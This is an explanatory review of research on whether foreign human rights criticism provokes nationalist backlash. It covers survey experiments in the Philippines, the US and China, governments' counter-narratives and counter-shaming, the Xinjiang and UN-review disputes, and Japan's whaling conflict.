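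In a second experiment with 3,000 people, Bassan-Nygate also varied whether the offending country was an American ally. Condemnation raised approval by about 1.4 points this time, and the gain was slightly larger when the target was an ally (by 0.2 points, p = 0.06). So approval at home gives governments a reason to criticise other countries, but not to single out rivals. If they do prefer to criticise rivals, it must be because criticising an ally does them more harm abroad, as Terman argues.

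The first experiment also found a small harm in the critic's own country. Opposition to torture in the United States fell from 5.8 to 5.6 on the seven-point scale among those who had read about the condemnation. Bassan-Nygate thinks this happened because people who feel their country has done something good become slightly more willing to excuse it for something bad. In the second experiment, this effect was significant only after statistical adjustments, so it may not be real.

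Defiance can even be useful to critics who mainly want to stigmatise the target. An angry reply seems to confirm their criticism and gives them something else to condemn. Public Seminar describes an example from 2014, when the American senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo. Cruz is unlikely to have expected this to get Liu out of prison. Some people in China responded by suggesting that the American embassy's address in Beijing should become "Snowden Street", after the man who had leaked American surveillance secrets.

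Cronin-Furman (2025), in *Beyond the Backlash*, thinks Terman's attention to mixed motives and multiple audiences is useful beyond relations between states. Campaign groups, for instance, have members and donors who may want them to speak out, whatever the effect on the target.

### Criticising friends, and the cost of silence

Terman advises governments to criticise their friends, accepting some risk to those partnerships. Conley Tyler (2026), in *The shamer's dilemma*, considers what this would mean for Australia. Its foreign minister, Penny Wong, issued 22 media releases in 2025 condemning human rights violations. The targets included Iran and Russia, which are unlikely to care what Australia thinks. Her statements about India, a partner, dealt with trade and cooperation.

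Conley Tyler thinks Australia should still condemn some rivals, because a prohibition such as the one on genocide may weaken if nobody objects when a state breaks it. But she suggests that Australia could also press a rival's friends to raise the matter with it, or set up a body independent of the government to report on friends and adversaries alike. The foreign minister then wouldn't have to criticise India in person. She admits that such quiet work is less satisfying for the public to hear about, and Bassan-Nygate's results suggest that a government would give up a lot of approval by keeping its criticism private.

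David Keen, who reviewed Terman's book in 2025, largely agrees with her, but he warns that engaging with an abusive government instead of criticising it publicly can turn into complicity. He had studied the end of Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009, when the army was attacking Tamil Tiger rebels and Tamil civilians. The government called its Western critics hypocritical and neo-imperial, which won it some support at home, much as Terman would predict. But Keen thinks Western governments also missed major chances to press Sri Lanka's government, particularly over the official "safe zones" for civilians, which were plainly unsafe.

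His other example is Sudan, whose government was a tentative Western ally during the famine of the late 1980s. According to Keen, the reluctance to shame it did great damage, and public exposure, when it finally came, helped to end the famine. Criticism by partners succeeded in this case, but Sudan moved closer to the Middle East in the 1990s, and Western governments lost influence in Sudan that they have never recovered. Terman's theory mostly treats friendship as something that exists before the criticism starts, but here the criticism seems to have weakened the friendship, and Western influence with it.

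## Whether citizens rally behind a criticised government

Terman's claim that leaders gain by defying their rivals depends on how citizens react. A defiant leader loses support if citizens agree with the critic, but if they side with the leader, foreign criticism produces a rally effect, a rise in citizens' support for their government or its policy. Researchers have tested this mainly with survey experiments, and they disagree about whether criticism raises or lowers support for a government.

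### Pride and learning

Most explanations of the rally effect assume that people's self-esteem depends partly on the groups they belong to. Someone who is proud of being Filipino or Chinese may take an attack on the country as an attack on herself. She then wants the criticism to be wrong. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for thinking that serves such a wish.

Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, describes several ways citizens might defend their country against criticism. They may look for flaws in the criticism and, if they find some, like the policy at issue better. They may keep their opinion of the policy but turn against anyone who criticises the country, which makes later campaigns harder. Or they may become more enthusiastic about their country and its leaders, whatever they think of the policy. All of these reactions should be more common among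 people who care a lot about their nation.

Jack Snyder thinks it is hard to shame leaders without also humiliating the public. He argues that the danger is greatest when outsiders seem to condemn local customs, because people take this as contempt and begin to fear for their group's independence and safety. Religious leaders and other established elites can then recruit them to resist. If that resistance turns into mass movements and lasting institutions, the critics may end up further from their goal than when they started. This process would take years, so a ten-minute experiment can test only its first step.

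The rival view is that citizens learn from criticism. They may find out what their government did, that other countries think it was wrong, or that they could lose something abroad because of it.

An invented example shows how the two views can be told apart. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that a police operation was justified or unjustified. She believes that Amnesty condemns 80 percent of unjustified operations and 20 percent of justified ones. When she hears that Amnesty has condemned this one, the probability that it was unjustified becomes

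*(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8*

and she should think worse of the police. If she believes that Amnesty condemns every police operation, the probability stays at 0.5 and her opinion shouldn't change. So learning from a critic who is fair, or merely useless, can lower approval or leave it alone, but it can't raise it.

If citizens think a critic objects mostly to policies that are good for their country, as they may think of an enemy, they can treat its condemnation as evidence that a policy is good. A rise in approval after criticism from a rival could therefore come from this inference as well as from pride. The inference is less likely to explain a rise after criticism from Amnesty, unless people see Amnesty as an enemy too.

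### Amnesty's criticism in the Philippines

Albek surveyed her 2,194 respondents in June 2024, and they roughly matched the adult population of the Philippines in age, gender and region. They all read about an invented attack in which the police injured several peaceful protesters and killed two. She modelled the wording on Filipino news reports and on arguments the government had used. She then asked whether people approved of the government's handling of the protests and whether they supported the government.

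People who also read Amnesty's condemnation were 7 points more approving of the crackdown and 4 points more supportive of the government than people who read only about the event. Those who read both the condemnation and the government's justification were 20 points more approving and 15 points more supportive than people who read only about the event.

These points are easy to misread. They don't mean that an extra 7 percent of people approved. Albek converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, so a point is a hundredth of the distance from the most negative answer to the most positive. With five possible answers there are four steps between the ends, and 7 points is

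*0.07 × 4 = 0.28*

of a step. This is what you would see if 28 people in every hundred had moved one answer towards "strongly approve" and the rest had stayed where they were. The 20 points for the condemnation and justification together amount to 0.8 of a step, which is a lot for a few sentences about the killing of two peaceful protesters.

Amnesty's condemnation alone had an effect only among people who had at least moderately supported the government beforehand. The government's replies had a stronger effect, raising approval of the crackdown even among people who had supported the government least.

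Albek suggests that Filipinos may have seen Amnesty as a foreign threat to their nation. Her results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that people defend politicians they like. Someone who had voted for the president might have been just as defensive if a Filipino newspaper had made the same accusation. Repeating the study with a domestic critic would help separate patriotism from party loyalty.

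The 20-point figure is even harder to interpret, because no group read the government's justification without Amnesty's criticism. A government that has shot protesters will usually defend itself at home whether or not foreigners complain, so measuring the effect of the criticism would require comparing people who read both with people who read only the justification. The justification alone might have raised approval by 20 points, in which case the criticism made no difference, or by 25, in which case the criticism lowered approval by 5. Unlike the 7-point figure, which is evidence of a rally effect, the 20-point figure is mostly evidence that official justifications work.

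The experiment also gave criticism little chance to inform participants, who all already knew that the protesters were peaceful, that two had died and that the government had given the orders. Real campaigners often spend most of their effort establishing facts like these. Albek suggests describing repression in neutral language, which would be closer to what her comparison group read.

### Criticism over a broken promise

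Foreign criticism had the opposite effect in US experiments on the Paris Agreement. Countries that join the agreement publicly pledge to limit their emissions, but face no legal or economic penalties under it if they break their pledges. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 American adults in 2018 to imagine that the United States had joined in 2021 and pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent. They then read that the government had passed laws that cut emissions by 25 percent, by 5 percent or not at all. Half the respondents also read that many countries had said "the US should be ashamed of itself".

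When the government had cut emissions by 5 percent, criticism reduced the share of people who approved of what it had done from 64 to 42 percent. Criticism made almost no difference when the government had done nothing (17 percent approved without it and 16 percent with it) or had kept its promise in full (73 and 70 percent).

Tingley and Tomz expected this pattern. Few people approve of a government that breaks its promise completely, so foreigners who condemn it only repeat what people already think. A government that has kept its promise can easily answer its critics. But a cut smaller than promised gives people reasons both to approve and to disapprove, and a critic can draw their attention to the reasons to disapprove.

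Criticism also increased the approval the government gained by keeping its promise. Without criticism, making a 25 percent cut instead of a 5 percent cut raised approval by 9 points. When other countries criticised the United States only if it fell short, the gain was about 30 points.

When the government had made the smaller cut, approval fell by 15 points among Republicans and 24 among Democrats. When foreigners criticised a government that had kept its promise, however, approval rose by 5 points among Republicans and fell by 9 among Democrats. The Republican rise may be due to chance, but this is where one would expect a rally effect, since the criticism was unfair and Republicans were the least keen on the policy that foreigners wanted.

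In follow-up experiments, the government answered its critics. When it apologised for the small cut and promised to do more, the loss of approval shrank from 22 points to 8. When it told other countries that they had no right to meddle, the loss was still 16. An American president would therefore have lost less approval by apologising than by being defiant, which is evidence against the theory that leaders benefit from defiance. Defiance helped somewhat among Republicans and independents but backfired among Democrats.

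### People who would rather not read it

Experiments like these make people read criticism they might never have come across. Gruffydd-Jones therefore asked 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021 which of three articles they would like to read. The articles were about American condemnation of China's response to COVID-19, foreign students getting vaccinated in Guangzhou, and monster movies. He then randomly assigned each person either the American criticism or the film article, regardless of their choice. In the article on American criticism, the US Secretary of State accused China of concealing the epidemic and said it "should be held responsible".

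About a third chose the criticism. Nationalists tended to avoid it, although Gruffydd-Jones had predicted that angry nationalists would seek it out. Of those who chose it, 62 percent were more nationalist than average, compared with 74 percent of those who did not.

The criticism had almost no effect on people who had wanted to read it. Among those who had not wanted to, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points on a 100-point scale and with local government by 4.8. They also became more likely to call China democratic and the best country in the world. Their opinion of the authorities' handling of COVID-19 hardly changed, probably because they had already lived through more than a year of it.

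But the same people became 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into the Chinese government's early response, which was more or less what China's critics wanted. They also became keener on an inquiry into the American response. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that they may have expected an inquiry to clear their government, or that the article had reminded them to worry about the virus. People can therefore rally behind their government and still want it investigated.

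The effect of criticism on a whole country would then depend on how many people it reaches. If everyone had to read the American statement, satisfaction with the central government would rise by roughly

*0.66 × 3 ≈ 2 points*

since about two thirds of people react and the rest don't. If only those who wanted to read it did so, satisfaction would barely move. Gruffydd-Jones concludes that campaigners who fear a backlash should avoid publicising their criticism widely in the target country. But the people who wanted to read the criticism weren't persuaded by it either, so keeping it quiet would avoid the harm without doing any good, at least through public opinion.

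The finding of no effect among willing readers is less certain than the rally among unwilling ones. Only 397 people chose to read the criticism, and about half of them were then given an article about monster movies instead. Everybody had seen the critical headline while choosing, so the comparison is between seeing only the headline and reading the full article. The difference between willing and unwilling readers in support for the government was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.031).

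### How the results compare

The next table shows how reading criticism changed people's answers, measured against the answers of similar people who did not read it. The American figures are changes in the percentage who approved, while the others are points on a 100-point scale, so only the direction of the changes is directly comparable.

| Experiment | Critic | Opinion of the conduct | Support for the government |
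|---|---|---|---|
| Albek, Philippines | Amnesty | +7 | +4 |
| Gruffydd-Jones, China, unwilling readers | United States | Little change | +3 |
| Gruffydd-Jones, China, willing readers | United States | Little change | Less than +1 |
| Tingley and Tomz, no emissions cut | Many countries | −1 | Not asked |
| Tingley and Tomz, 5 percent cut | Many countries | −22 | Not asked |
| Tingley and Tomz, 25 percent cut | Many countries | −3 | Not asked |

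Other researchers have found results in both directions. Brian Greenhill and Dan Reiter (2022) studied criticism connected with the UN Convention against Torture. According to Albek, they found that criticism by international campaign groups made citizens more supportive of their government and less supportive of ending the abuse. Terman, whose experiments had similar results, told UChicago News that foreign shaming increases nationalist feeling and hostility towards human rights advocacy.

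In Israel, Abramson, Menon and Gitlin (2025) found that criticism from non-Israelis made Israelis less supportive of efforts to improve Palestinians' human rights. In India, Liou (2024), in *Three Essays on the Initiation and Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, told people about foreign sanctions over human rights and about their own government's objections to them. This reduced their support for human rights and their sympathy for anti-government protesters, largely because they saw the country imposing the sanctions as a threat. However, sanctions hurt people in ways that verbal criticism doesn't, and the government's objections may have caused much of the effect, as they seem to have done in the Philippines.

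Ausderan (2014), McEntire and colleagues (2015) and Koliev, Page and Tallberg (2022), however, all found that criticism turned people against what their government was doing. Schmidt also points to survey experiments by Guess and Coppock (2020) whose results are inconsistent with backlash. The rally effect therefore isn't universal, and researchers need to work out when it happens.

### Why the results differ

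Albek attributes the difference to the country. She notes that the studies in which criticism raised opposition to abuses mostly come from Western liberal democracies, whereas Filipinos may be quicker to see Amnesty as a foreign attacker. The results from China and India fit this explanation. But Greenhill and Reiter found a backlash, and Albek lists their study among experiments run almost entirely in the United States and Western Europe. The Philippine and American experiments also differed in critic, subject and wording, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

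The critic's identity clearly matters in some places. In Gruffydd-Jones's earlier experiment in China, American criticism of the country's record on women's rights reduced people's grievances, while criticism from the African Union did not. But Amnesty's criticism raised support for the Philippine government even though Amnesty isn't a geopolitical rival of the Philippines. In January 2021 Tingley and Tomz told another 2,878 Americans that the criticism came from allies, from non-allies or from both. Approval fell by 13 to 19 points whoever the critics were, with no significant difference between allies and non-allies. This is weaker evidence against Terman's theory than it looks, because "countries that were not US allies" might make people think of Switzerland as easily as Russia. Naming China as the critic would be a fairer test.

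The subject may matter because a pledge lets critics cite a standard the country chose for itself, which makes it harder for the government to complain about foreign values. But governments that join the Convention against Torture have made a promise too, and that didn't prevent the backlash Greenhill and Reiter found. The title of a 2022 article by Spektor, Mignozzetti and Fasolin, *Nationalist Backlash Against Foreign Climate Shaming*, suggests that criticism over climate change can also provoke a backlash. Gruffydd-Jones thinks the response depends on whether a government has already made the subject a matter of national pride, as China and Israel have done with human rights.

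The effect of criticism might also depend on whether people already knew about the abuse. Criticism should lower approval most when people learn something new from it. Prior knowledge probably explains why American criticism didn't change Chinese opinions about COVID-19. It doesn't explain the difference between the Philippine and American results, because both groups of respondents had just read what their government had done. It also doesn't explain why criticism sometimes raises approval.

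The Americans may have had nobody to defend, because they were judging an imaginary future administration with no named president or party. Albek's respondents were judging a government that many of them already supported, and only its supporters reacted to Amnesty. If this explanation is right, criticising a real American president over a real broken pledge would lower approval less than Tingley and Tomz found, and might raise it among the president's own voters. Researchers could test this by naming the president in half of the questionnaires.

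The researchers also asked different questions. Tingley and Tomz asked people what they thought of the government's actions, but not how they felt about their leaders or their country. In China, those broader feelings rose while opinions of the policy stayed the same. An American could think less of the emissions policy after foreign criticism and still feel more patriotic, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

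### From opinion to policy

A rally effect can worsen a government's conduct only if the change in opinion lasts, enough people hear the criticism, and the government cares what they think. These experiments measured answers within minutes, so they provide no evidence that the change lasts. Gruffydd-Jones's experiment suggests that many of the people most likely to rally would avoid the news if they could.

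Public opinion affects policy in some cases. Tingley and Tomz cite research showing that it has a significant influence on environmental policy in democracies, though other scholars think the influence is modest. Even in China, large protests against COVID-19 lockdowns were a major factor in ending them, according to Gruffydd-Jones. But those protests grew out of people's experiences within China, so while they show that the Chinese government can give way to its citizens, they are not evidence either way on whether foreign criticism can make it more stubborn.

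Some leaders have mentioned foreign criticism in their re-election campaigns, so they evidently believe, as Terman does, that defying foreigners wins them support. This belief could affect policy even if it is wrong, because a president afraid of looking weak may refuse a concession that most voters wouldn't have minded.

A rally would change a government's conduct only where public disapproval had been holding it back. Suppose a government wants to break up another protest but worries about losing its moderate supporters. If foreign criticism makes those supporters more tolerant of police violence, the government may go ahead. A dictator who never worried about public opinion would be no freer to act than before. In the Philippines, criticism alone neither encouraged nor discouraged the government's opponents, who are presumably the people most likely to protest.

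Schmidt's study of the UN review lottery comes closest to testing the whole process. He found that people in the country under review searched Google more for topics related to human rights, so at least some of them seem to have noticed the review. Repression did not rise in review years, as it should have if people had rallied behind their governments and the governments had taken advantage of it.

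This is the best available evidence against the idea that criticism generally leads citizens to rally behind their government, which in turn leads to more repression. However, the reviews are mild, and Schmidt didn't measure whether citizens became more supportive of their governments. Researchers could test this by using the same lottery to compare opinion polls from countries under review with polls from countries that were not. If support rose during reviews and repression didn't, the rally effect would be real but mostly harmless. If support didn't rise at all, the reactions seen in experiments may not occur outside them.

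## How governments answer their critics

Governments usually reply to foreign criticism, so their citizens seldom hear the criticism by itself. In a country like China, the government also decides how much of it they read. A hostile public reaction may therefore stem more from the reply than from the criticism. Albek calls such a reply a counter-narrative, because it competes with the critic's account of what happened. Earlier studies of these replies had mostly covered one or two cases each.

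She chose 20 cases of killing, torture, disappearance or political imprisonment from Amnesty's regional overviews for 2003 to 2021, varying region, period and level of democracy as much as possible. For each case she collected officials' statements about the criticism, which numbered from five to more than 50. Eighteen governments justified the abuse, and eleven appealed to sovereignty. She counts 14 that attacked the critic's credibility, but the entries for individual countries add up to 16. Only Australia and Tanzania relied on a single argument. Honduras and Guinea used none of the three, probably because they had attracted comparatively little criticism.

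Albek searched English-language sources, so she will have missed some of what governments told their citizens in other languages. Those statements are the most likely to provoke a public reaction.

### Justification, credibility and sovereignty

To justify an abuse, a government usually names a threat, the group behind it, and a reason why force is necessary. Azerbaijan's government accused the opposition in 2013 of organising a violent protest that endangered the state. China's government described the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, as a terrorist threat. Albek was struck by how similar the arguments were, given that Azerbaijan had arrested some opponents and China had interned people on a massive scale.

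A government attacks a critic's credibility by saying the critic has the facts wrong or a hidden motive. In November 2026, the US State Department accused the UN Human Rights Council of pushing "anti-American rhetoric" when explaining why it was ignoring the Council, according to ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun* (2026). Governments often add this argument to others but seldom make it their main reply. Albek found only one case, Azerbaijan's, in which a government did so.

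A government that appeals to sovereignty denies that outsiders have any right to judge it, without disputing the facts. Myanmar's representative at the UN rejected a resolution on the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority, as "unwarranted" and asked the UN to respect national sovereignty. Myanmar's government reserved this argument for foreign audiences and talked mainly about security at home. Officials have made similar arguments in defense of whaling in Japan and anti-LGBT laws in Uganda.

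Other governments combine the two, which is more dangerous for local activists. In 2016 Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, said that opponents his government had detained and allegedly tortured were "slaves for the West" who wanted to destabilise the country. He portrayed them as a security threat because they were working for foreigners, and Western protests on their behalf could only make that claim sound more plausible. Albek found this combination mostly in former colonies and countries with a history of hostility to the United States.

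She concludes that foreign attention can undermine the people it is supposed to protect. It gives a ruler something to cite against his critics, but Jammeh might have called his opponents Western slaves even if no Western government had mentioned them.

### Is it the reply that does the damage?

In Albek's Philippine experiment, the government's justification raised approval of the crackdown more than Amnesty's criticism did. People who read an appeal to sovereignty or an attack on Amnesty's credibility also approved more than those who read only about the event, though the difference was smaller.

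Foreign critics may still share the blame for some of a government's replies. A government can cite security even if nobody abroad has criticized it, but it can only object to foreign interference after a foreigner has spoken. If that appeal to sovereignty turns people against a protest movement, the criticism that provoked it is part of the cause.

Governments' replies also have to persuade foreigners, who may be deciding whether to impose sanctions. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, tested such replies on members of the American public and on foreign policy professionals from around the world, using allegations of military aggression and human rights abuses. People became less willing to punish the accused government if it denied the facts or said that special circumstances made the law inapplicable. Attacking the law or the institutions behind it had no significant effect.

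International organisations could fully undo the effect of a government's denial by contradicting it, but only partly undo the effect of a claim that special circumstances justified its conduct. Satellite photographs can show that a camp exists, but not whether a terrorist threat made it necessary. This may explain why nearly every government in Albek's study chose justification, which works at home and is hard to rebut abroad.

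Myanmar appealed to sovereignty when addressing foreigners, though the same results suggest that this argument is least likely to persuade them. Its diplomats were speaking to other governments, many of which would also like the UN to leave them alone, and probably didn't care much what ordinary Americans thought.

*Strategies of Contestation* reports a survey experiment on alleged violations of rules about torture, trade and chemical weapons. It finds that a government's response to an accusation can reduce the backlash and even benefit the government politically, but only within limits set by its own supporters' views on foreign policy.

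### Counter-shaming

A government may publicise the critic's own violations instead of defending itself, a reply known as counter-shaming or whataboutism. In May 2021 Belarus forced a passenger plane to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident on board. When the United States and the European Union condemned this, Russia's foreign ministry brought up the Bolivian president's plane, which had to land in Vienna in 2013 because of a false report that it was carrying Edward Snowden.

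The Soviet Union used to answer American criticism by mentioning lynching. *Call Me By Your Name* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2025) cites experiments by Chow and Levin that tested whether such replies work on Americans. In 2021 they asked 2,452 adults to imagine that Russia, Turkey or Germany had either mistreated refugees or secretly given 60 million dollars to a candidate in a French election. In the scenario, the US government condemned the offence and threatened to punish it, and the accused country then declined to comment, denied wrongdoing, or accused the United States of something in return.

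The table shows how many percentage points each accusation took off Americans' support for their own government, compared with no comment.

| What the accused country brought up | Approval of US behaviour | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent US conduct | −18 | −10 |
| Similar US conduct decades ago | −13 | −9 |
| US torture of terrorist suspects | −7 | No significant change |

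Accusations from Russia and Germany had almost the same effect. When the accusation cited a recent and similar example, approval fell by 21 points if it came from Russia and 22 if it came from Germany. This result fits poorly with the idea, which Terman applies to shaming, that the speaker's relationship with the listener determines the effect. The source probably matters little because counter-shaming reminds people of facts about their own country, which are true whoever states them.

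A second experiment in 2022, with 3,200 Americans, tested how the US government could reply to criticism. In the refugee scenario, admitting fault and describing reforms won back 11 points of approval, and pointing to America's record of accepting refugees won back 8. In the election scenario, no reply won back approval, including a claim that American interference was meant to promote democracy.

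Respondents in these experiments also read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accused country's counter-accusation. Real counter-shaming lacks that confirmation, so the experiments favoured the accused country in this respect. They also measured opinion in the criticising country, so they show how a target might escape punishment, not that criticism makes its conduct worse.

### What Chinese readers learn from American racism

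Counter-shaming also reaches a domestic audience. Gruffydd-Jones examined the *People's Daily* from 1979 to 2023 and found that it ran almost twice as many stories about American racism in the 28 days after the United States criticised human rights in China as at other times. The difference remained after he adjusted for how much the *New York Times* was writing about race, so it did not simply reflect events in America.

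In a 2019 online survey of 974 people in China, some read a paragraph about discrimination against minorities in the United States, and others read a neutral one about minority groups around the world. As the Communist Party would hope, the first group was more likely to view the United States negatively (69 percent, compared with 59 percent of the second group). It was also more likely to choose the highest level of patriotism (75 percent, compared with 66 percent).

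But the same paragraph made people more critical of China. They rated discrimination at home almost 7 points more serious on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0015), and the share who rated it above 50 rose from 16 to 24 percent. Their support for laws and policies to protect minorities rose slightly, by about 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. A smaller survey the year before found much the same.

His explanation is that Chinese censors normally keep minority rights out of public discussion. A newspaper that condemns American racism has to explain what is wrong with racism, and readers can then apply the idea to their own country. When his team told 70 people in public places about sex discrimination in America in 2016, 26 brought up women's rights in China without prompting.

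This evidence has limits. People who had just read a paragraph deploring discrimination may have felt that they should deplore it too. Very few respondents belonged to minorities. He also asked about minorities in general, because questions about particular groups would have been too sensitive, but someone can worry about discrimination in general and still believe that the Uyghurs are dangerous.

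Still, denouncing another country's abuses has sometimes led citizens to criticise their own government. In April 2022, during the COVID-19 lockdown of Shanghai, the Chinese Communist Party promoted a hashtag calling America the country with the biggest human rights deficit. It got more than 580 million views in one night, largely because people were using it to complain about China. Similarly, when Arab governments denounced American torture at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq in 2004, their own citizens started talking about torture in Jordan and Yemen. When new reports of American torture came out in 2014, Arab leaders were much less eager to publicise them.

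Counter-shaming can protect a government from punishment abroad and increase patriotism somewhat at home without weakening public support for the norm. In China, it seems to have slightly strengthened that support.

### China's defence of its policy in Xinjiang

A government can first deny a policy and then justify it, as China did over its treatment of the Uyghurs. The authorities began mass internment in 2017. In August 2018 a Chinese official told a UN committee that there were no re-education centres in Xinjiang. By October, when satellite pictures of the camps were circulating, the regional government was describing them as vocational training centres that kept people away from extremism.

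China then had other countries defend it. In July 2019, 22 states, most of them Western, wrote to the president of the Human Rights Council to object to the detentions in Xinjiang. Within days, 37 other states had signed a rival letter praising China's "remarkable achievements in the field of human rights". They included Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, while no Muslim-majority country had signed the critical letter. That made it much easier for China to present the criticism as a Western campaign.

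China has also punished its critics. In March 2021 the European Union sanctioned four Chinese officials and one organisation over Xinjiang. China responded the same day by sanctioning ten Europeans and four organisations, including members of the European Parliament, a German research institute and Adrian Zenz, a researcher who had published evidence about the camps. This also hurt China, because the European Parliament then refused to consider an investment agreement that the two sides had spent seven years negotiating.

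In August 2022 the UN's human rights office reported that China might have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. Western states asked the Human Rights Council only to debate the report. On 6 October the Council rejected the motion by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions, so it would have passed if three of the abstainers had voted for it. Of the Council's 13 African members, eight voted against the debate, four abstained and only Somalia voted for it.

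Chinese money seems to explain the African votes only in part. Albek examined what Tanzania and Zambia said at the UN between 1991 and 2023, and found that both had defended China over Xinjiang, Tibet or Hong Kong since 2020, a period when relatively little Chinese money was coming into Africa. She thinks China can get support on the few subjects it cares about most, however much a country depends on it at the time. Both countries had stopped criticising abuses abroad around 2011, once Chinese finance gave them an alternative to Western donors, and she sees this mainly as African governments following their own preferences.

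China's defence kept Xinjiang off the Council's agenda. Mass internment had started before most of the criticism, so the defence isn't evidence that criticism made the abuse worse.

### The United States and its UN review

Democracies defend themselves in much the same ways. In Albek's study, Australia, Brazil, Peru and the United States all justified the abuse. The United States has since gone further than any other country by refusing to take part in the Universal Periodic Review of its own record.

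The United States was due to have its human rights record reviewed at the UN in November 2025, along with 13 other countries. That August, a State Department official told Reuters that the country would neither attend nor submit its report (Marshall and Le Poidevin, 2025, *US withdraws from key UN human rights report*). Officials said that taking part would imply support for the Human Rights Council, which in their view ignored the worst violators. They also said the United States wouldn't accept lectures from members such as Venezuela, China and Sudan, although Venezuela's term on the Council had ended in 2022.

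The Trump administration had withdrawn from the Council earlier that year, accusing it of bias against the United States and Israel. The withdrawal doesn't explain the refusal to attend the review, because the first Trump administration had also left the Council and still attended its review.

The Council postponed the review for a year, hoping the United States would change its mind. On 10 November 2026 the United States was absent again, and the Council put the review off until January 2027, according to Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, so the refusal has already given China some material for counter-shaming. Israel also missed a review, in January 2013, but it attended one that October, and no state other than the United States has stayed away from the whole process.

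A government can avoid review by staying away, at least in the short run, because the UN Human Rights Council says it can't review a country in its absence. ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026) calls on the Council's members to put the United States under tighter scrutiny instead. The American Civil Liberties Union and its allies have asked the UN human rights chief for an update on rights in the United States early in 2027, which wouldn't need Washington's cooperation.

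The refusal is plainly defiance, but is much harder to call backlash. Critics object to the administration's deportations and its killings of alleged drug smugglers at sea, but there is no sign that it adopted either policy because of the UN. The greater danger may be to the review itself, which has depended on every government attending. A government that dreads its next review can now cite the American refusal as a precedent.

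### Does a government that justifies itself concede the norm?

Even while refusing to attend, the State Department complained that the Council was failing to uphold its own values. Hardly any government, the United States included, claims that it may treat people as it likes, and some scholars find this encouraging. A government that says it tortured nobody, or had to detain people because of terrorism, has accepted that torture and detention need explaining. The spiral model depends on campaigners later holding the government to such statements, whether or not it meant them.

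American policy on torture after the September 2001 attacks is an example of how this might happen. According to Morse and Pratt, the Bush administration sought exemptions from the rules on interrogation but avoided openly rejecting the legal principles, and American policy eventually moved back towards compliance. The United States in 2004 is the only case in Albek's study where the government replied mainly with concessions.

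By 2019 China's government was announcing that Xinjiang had gone more than two years without a terrorist attack, which weakened its own counter-terrorism case for the detention centres there. That December it declared that all the trainees had graduated. But journalists and researchers have found that many Uyghurs were by then serving long prison sentences, so a change in the justification may have made little difference to the people detained.

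Almost every government justifies itself, so a justification is weak evidence of what a government will do next. Whether anyone can hold the government to what it said probably matters more. American officials had to face courts, a free press and an election. Chinese officials faced none of these and could stop people at home from pointing out the contradiction.

Campaigners can also get trapped into arguing on a government's terms. Katzenstein, in *Reverse-Rhetorical Entrapment*, notes that before September 2001 Human Rights Watch could object to torture simply because it was a crime. Afterwards, governments defended torture by its results, and the organisation began to argue about results too. Doing so is natural and may persuade people who don't care about the law, but a campaigner who opposes torture because it produces bad intelligence will have trouble objecting if it ever produces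 good intelligence.

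## Japan's whaling dispute and its exit from the International Whaling Commission

Japan argued with its critics over whaling for more than thirty years, and in 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission (IWC), where most of the argument took place. The IWC dates from 1948, and its founding treaty required it both to conserve whales and to develop the whaling industry. Its membership grew from 14 countries to 39 by 1983, and many of the new members had no whalers or wanted whaling to stop, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *When Shaming Fails*, an extract from a 2021 article by the political scientist Michal Kolmaš.

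In 1982 the Commission voted for a moratorium, which set every commercial catch limit at zero from 1986, and undertook to consider other limits by 1990. Japan objected, which allowed it to continue whaling, but withdrew the objection in 1986 after talks with the United States, according to *捕鯨をめぐる情勢* (2025), the Fisheries Agency of Japan's overview of whaling policy. The United States had threatened to cut the quota of Japanese boats fishing in American waters. Kolmaš thinks Japan decided that this fishing mattered more than whaling.

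Japan killed 2,769 whales in 1986, counting the Antarctic season that began that year, and 241 in 1988, according to International Whaling Commission figures. No later campaign against Japanese whaling achieved a reduction of this size. The pressure behind it came from Japan's closest ally, which could withdraw something Japan valued, much as Terman's theory would predict.

### Research whaling and the fights at sea

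Those 241 whales were officially for research. The treaty lets members issue their own permits to kill whales for science and requires them to use the carcasses, so the meat went on sale. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* counts 840 whales that Japan killed under such permits in the 31 years before the moratorium, and 8,715 minke whales in the Antarctic alone in roughly two decades after it. Critics called the research a front for commercial whaling. As the criticism grew, the annual catch rose, reaching 1,238 whales in 2005. This looks like backlash if the count starts in 1988, but not if it starts in 1986.

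Greenpeace began interfering with the Antarctic hunt in the late 1980s. Sea Shepherd, a more militant group founded by Paul Watson, ran eleven campaigns between 2002 and 2017, in which its crews attacked whaling ships with water jets, foul-smelling butyric acid and signal rockets. The Taipei Times (2013) reported that activists disrupted the whalers four times during the 48-day hunt of 2012–13 and that the fleet spent 21 days avoiding them. The fleet returned with 103 minke whales, the fewest since the programme began. Japan's fisheries minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, called the disruption "unforgivable sabotage".

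The activists' sabotage evidently saved whales. In the eight seasons from 2006/07, the fleet killed 3,031 Antarctic minkes against a target of about 6,800. Part of the shortfall was due to a fire aboard the factory ship, which cut the first season short.

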